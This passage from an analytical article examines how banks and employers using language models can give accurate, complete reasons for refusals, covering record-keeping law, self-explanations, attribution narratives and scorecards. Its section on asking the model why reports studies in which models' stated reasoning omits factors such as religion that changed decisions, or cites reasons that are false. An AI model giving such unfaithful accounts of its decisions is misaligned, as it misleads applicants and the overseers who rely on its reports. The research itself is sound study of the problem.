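The Colorado General Assembly also made vendors responsible for part of the record. They must tell their customers within a reasonable time about updates likely to materially affect a system's output, including changes to model parameters or default settings. A rejected applicant can ask for the system's name and, if it has one, its version number. But vendors must keep each record for three years after creating it, while employers must keep theirs for three years after each decision. If an employer rejects someone in December 2029 using a version that the vendor documented in January 2027, the vendor could delete its documentation in January 2030, but the employer would have to keep its own records until December 2032. The statute does not expressly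 require anyone to keep the model itself, so an employer that wants to rerun an old decision needs a contract requiring the vendor to preserve it.

In Europe, the GDPR forbids a company to keep personal data for longer than it needs them, and 32 altered copies of a loan file are still personal data. A bank that expects to defend its decisions has a legitimate reason to keep these records, but it should set a date for deleting them.

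## Would another way of producing reasons meet the duty better?

A lender that doubts its attributions can get reasons in other ways. It can prompt the language model to explain the refusal, or have a language model turn attribution scores into prose. It can also use a simple scorecard to make the decision, with the language model only extracting facts from the applicant's file. Whatever the method, the reasons still have to be accurate, principal, complete, specific, understandable and ready in time.

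### Asking the model why

Asking the model for its reasons takes the least effort. The bank adds a question to the prompt, or reads the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. The text is ready in seconds and usually names facts that an applicant would recognise, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, measured how often written reasoning leaves out a factor that changed a decision. They gave seven models from 2025 up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, in pairs that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion. They reported a factor as unmentioned if it changed decisions significantly more often one way than the other and the reasoning mentioned it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

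Five of the seven models favoured women in this way, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B approved applicants who seemed proficient in English 4.8 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where religion changed the decision. In one pair of files with identical finances, the model's reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one file and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A letter based on that reasoning would give the ratio as the reason, even though it was the same in both files.

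The effects are small, and the models' explanations did include many other factors that changed their decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations mentioned demographic facts far more often than the other models' did, although in loan files they tended to call those facts irrelevant to underwriting. The study counts such a statement as a mention, though it would hardly serve as disclosure by a lender.

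Hiring rationales have a similar gap. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had models estimate salaries and write short recommendations for matched résumés. In a test on 300 résumés, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimated salary in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter. The same cues rarely had a significant effect on how warm or assertive the recommendations' adjectives were. An employer that checked the tone of the recommendations for bias would often have missed the effect on estimated salaries.

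Some of the reasons that models state are false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models answer quiz questions by choosing among candidates, then say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. When the models named a specific fact as missing, it was in the profile about 32 per cent of the time. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length (an odds ratio of 3.57), but the result did not replicate in a second group of three.

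Some evidence supports self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps other models predict what it will do with a slightly different input. The explanations helped for every model tested, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Self-explanations therefore carry information about how a model decides. But even for the best models, about two thirds of the wrong predictions stayed wrong, and a refusal letter has to give the right reasons for one particular applicant. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. A lender hardly needs a general measure, though, if it can see that changing one sentence of the input reversed the decision and that the model's reasoning never mentioned that sentence.

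Accurate predictions of default would not show that a model's stated reasons are faithful either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, but it found that the final answer step was less faithful when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. If that holds for credit, stated reasons would be least trustworthy for applicants close to the threshold.

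Asking a model to explain its decision may also change the decision. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés and report that prompting for an explanation may amplify bias. A bank can avoid this problem by asking only after a refusal, but the model is then explaining a decision it has already made.

Training might make a model's stated reasons more accurate. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the skill carried over to settings outside the training data. They point out that anyone with access to the model could make the edit instead of relying on the prediction. The bank can best use a model's stated reasons as suggestions, checking each one by changing the file and rerunning the model.

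### True reasons that leave people refused

An accurate reason can still be unhelpful to an applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* describes a family that applies for public housing but has too many assets and owns a home, either of which disqualifies it. Gemma 4 12B's explanation mentioned only the assets, so a family that reduced them in response would be refused again because of the home.

The study defines when an explanation can help. Let *R*₁ to *R*ₘ be the sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, leaving aside what the person is asking for, and let *C* be the facts in the explanation that the person could change. Changing those facts can reverse the decision only if *C* includes something from every set:

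$$C \cap R_j \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } j$$

The family's two sets are {assets} and {home}, and an explanation that cites only assets misses the second.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* applied this test to explanations that 20 models gave for refusals under seven sets of written rules, including rules on food assistance and student aid. Depending on the model, 74 to 97 per cent of the explanations gave a reason that applied. Where several reasons applied, the share of explanations that could lead to approval ranged from 23 to 99 per cent. Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored between 92 and 99 per cent on this second measure, but averaged 84 per cent on refusals with four or more independent reasons.

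Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points, but it also made the explanations longer. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, a working explanation had to list an average of 4.5 facts to change, which is more than the four reasons the CFPB considers helpful. A notice could therefore follow the official comments and still not tell the applicant everything they would need to change to get approved.

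Concrete advice did worse. Thirteen models wrote directly to the person, and making exactly the changes they proposed led to approval in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

These models had access to the rules they were explaining, but a bank whose language model decides applications has no such rules to provide. Without the rules, the share of Gemma 4 31B's explanations that could lead to approval fell from 97 to 58 per cent. This failing matters more in Europe than in the United States, where a notice need not tell applicants how to get approved. A bank that gives this advice should first test it on the applicant's file.

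### Turning scores into prose

A bank can instead calculate attributions and have a language model write them up. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 loans from the online lender LendingClub, using two conventional credit models with 24 factors each. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a ranked list of the factors and asked them to repeat it. Of 3,000 answers, 2,999 repeated it exactly, and the other changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in the name of a factor.

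The researchers then withheld the ranking and asked for the four most important factors. These are the average shares that matched the credit model's own top four, from the worst language model to the best:

| Credit model | No examples in the prompt | Two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6% to 20% | 18% to 52% |
| XGBoost, built from decision trees | 10% to 23% | 20% to 38% |

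Picking four of the 24 factors at random would match 17 per cent on average, so some of the language models did worse than chance. The logistic regression's ranking may partly explain this. It multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's value without comparing the applicant with anyone else, so a factor can rank high even if it is much the same for everybody. Even so, a language model's guess at another model's reasons is no substitute for calculating them.

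Copying a list is also much easier than writing a letter. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) checked the explanation that Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote from attributions for one applicant. The applicant earned 92,000 dollars a year, wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture and had a predicted default probability of 94 per cent. The size of the loan contributed most to that figure, nearly three times as much as the next factor, but the explanation omitted it. The explanation instead listed renting, age, income and the purpose of the loan as reasons for the high risk, although only renting had raised the risk and the other three had lowered it.

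Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one case from a small, old model gives no error rate. They recommend that software check every text before it goes out to confirm that each factor it names was supplied and has the right direction, and that the largest factor appears. A fixed template would replace any text that failed. The prompt could also be safer, because it included the applicant's whole profile and factors that had counted in the applicant's favour, and a refusal letter needs neither.

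Larger models make fewer of these mistakes. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five models explain 400 unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees and students. This is how often the text gave the right direction for each main factor:

| Model | German credit data | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
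| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

In 86 per cent of the errors, the text presented a fact that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal. Most of these claims sound reasonable. In the German data, for example, having no checking account had counted in applicants' favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly.

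Such errors can fall more heavily on one group. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always helped, but GPT-4o mini described it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range. The text was right about whether the most important factor helped or hurt for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men. The experience figure caused this gap, so hiding the employee's sex from the model would not close it.

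Other differences came from the group label itself. In data on law school applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer, typically saying that race and gender had played no part, for 38 per cent of non-white applicants and 12 per cent of white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10 per cent. The texts had a limit of 250 words, and those with a disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other facts. Labels also affected tone, with GPT-4o mini writing slightly more negatively about older borrowers when the prompt gave their age as 25.

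Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant group differences when they used the two most accurate models and withheld protected attributes, but with 100 people per dataset, they could have missed small differences. Withholding race and sex should be easy for most US lenders, which generally aren't allowed to ask for them.

Even a perfect narrator cannot make the attributions more accurate. If they wrongly rank the loan number first, the letter will clearly present the loan number as the main reason. The prose is also more useful in Europe than in the United States, where a lender can name a factor in a fixed phrase.

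### A scorecard fed by a language model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations added afterwards. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, summarises her concern that the explanation of a black-box model can be wrong even when the model is right, because the explanation is a separate approximation. If a scorecard goes wrong, an analyst can identify the line responsible.

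Scorecards convert log-odds into points. Lenders choose how many points should double the odds of repayment, and each fact then costs the applicant:

$$\text{points lost} = \frac{\text{points to double the odds}}{\ln 2} \times \text{increase in log-odds of default}$$

Suppose a 20-point drop in the score doubles the odds of default. A late payment that raises the log-odds of default by 0.8 then lowers the score by 23 points, and a contract that ends soon, which raises them by 0.6, lowers it by 17. The score is calculated from these points, so the bank doesn't need to approximate each factor's effect. The bank can also rank the reasons with the two methods that the official comments on Regulation B accept.

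The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, which increases lenders' losses. Recent figures give this some support. On Pratama and Tseng's data, logistic regression scored 0.866 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.940, and their most complex model scored 0.954. At the thresholds they chose, logistic regression missed 473 of 1,422 defaults and wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers as likely defaulters, while the random forest missed 370 defaults and wrongly flagged 44 good borrowers. XGBoost also clearly beat logistic regression in the study by Geng and colleagues.

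A good scorecard might close part of that gap. According to the textbook chapter, scorecards capture nonlinear effects by dividing each fact into bands, and they can give two facts a joint entry if their combination matters. The loss of accuracy is small for many consumer portfolios, according to the same chapter.

A bank considering a language model should compare the scorecard with that model rather than with XGBoost. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), three small language models that predicted loan repayment directly scored 0.59 to 0.67 on the same scale, though on different data. Azime and colleagues' models fell short of logistic regression in their default format. These models are all old or small, so a current one might do better, but the bank would have to show that it did before giving up the scorecard's exact reasons.

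### What the scorecard leaves unexplained

The reasons exactly describe how the scorecard used the facts it received, but they can be wrong if the language model misread the file.

Published error rates for extraction from loan files are hard to find, but two of the studies above checked similar extraction. Van den Bulck and colleagues had a language model pull facts and claims out of 100 short explanations. It was fully correct for 94, which is consistent with a true error rate of about 3 to 12 per cent. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, the extracting model missed, in 2 to 8 per cent of cases, a fact that the text named word for word. Bank statements and résumés are longer and messier than the texts in these studies.

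Errors may also be more common for some groups. If the model often misses income from casual work or from relatives, the scorecard will record no income and deduct points. The letter will give "income" as the reason, without disclosing that the bank's software makes more mistakes on some people's files than on others'. To detect this, the bank would have to compare a sample of extracted records with the original files for each group.

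Much depends on whether the language model has to fill in the form with facts or judgements. Suppose an applicant writes, "I left work in 2023 to look after my mother." The year she left is a stated fact. But a field called "job stability, from 1 to 5" requires a judgement, and any bias the model has about carers, or about women, could affect the number it enters. The scorecard would then show that she lost 17 points for job stability, but not why she got a 2. Given the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found, the model could also score formal English higher in a field for "quality of application".

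The bank can limit the form to dates, amounts and yes-or-no facts, and require the model to quote the words that support each entry. Ordinary software can then confirm that the quotation is in the file, but not that it supports the entry. The bank can also swap names in the file and check that the extracted facts stay the same. It should repeat that test whenever it rewords the instructions, because *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) warns that a slight change to a prompt might trigger previously hidden biases.

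The applicant is well placed to find the remaining errors. Before calculating the score, a bank could show her the extracted record and ask her to correct it. This would take a few minutes and catch a wrong date before it became a reason for refusal. She could also see what the form leaves out. For example, if it has no field for her brother's help with the bills, that help can't affect her score either way.
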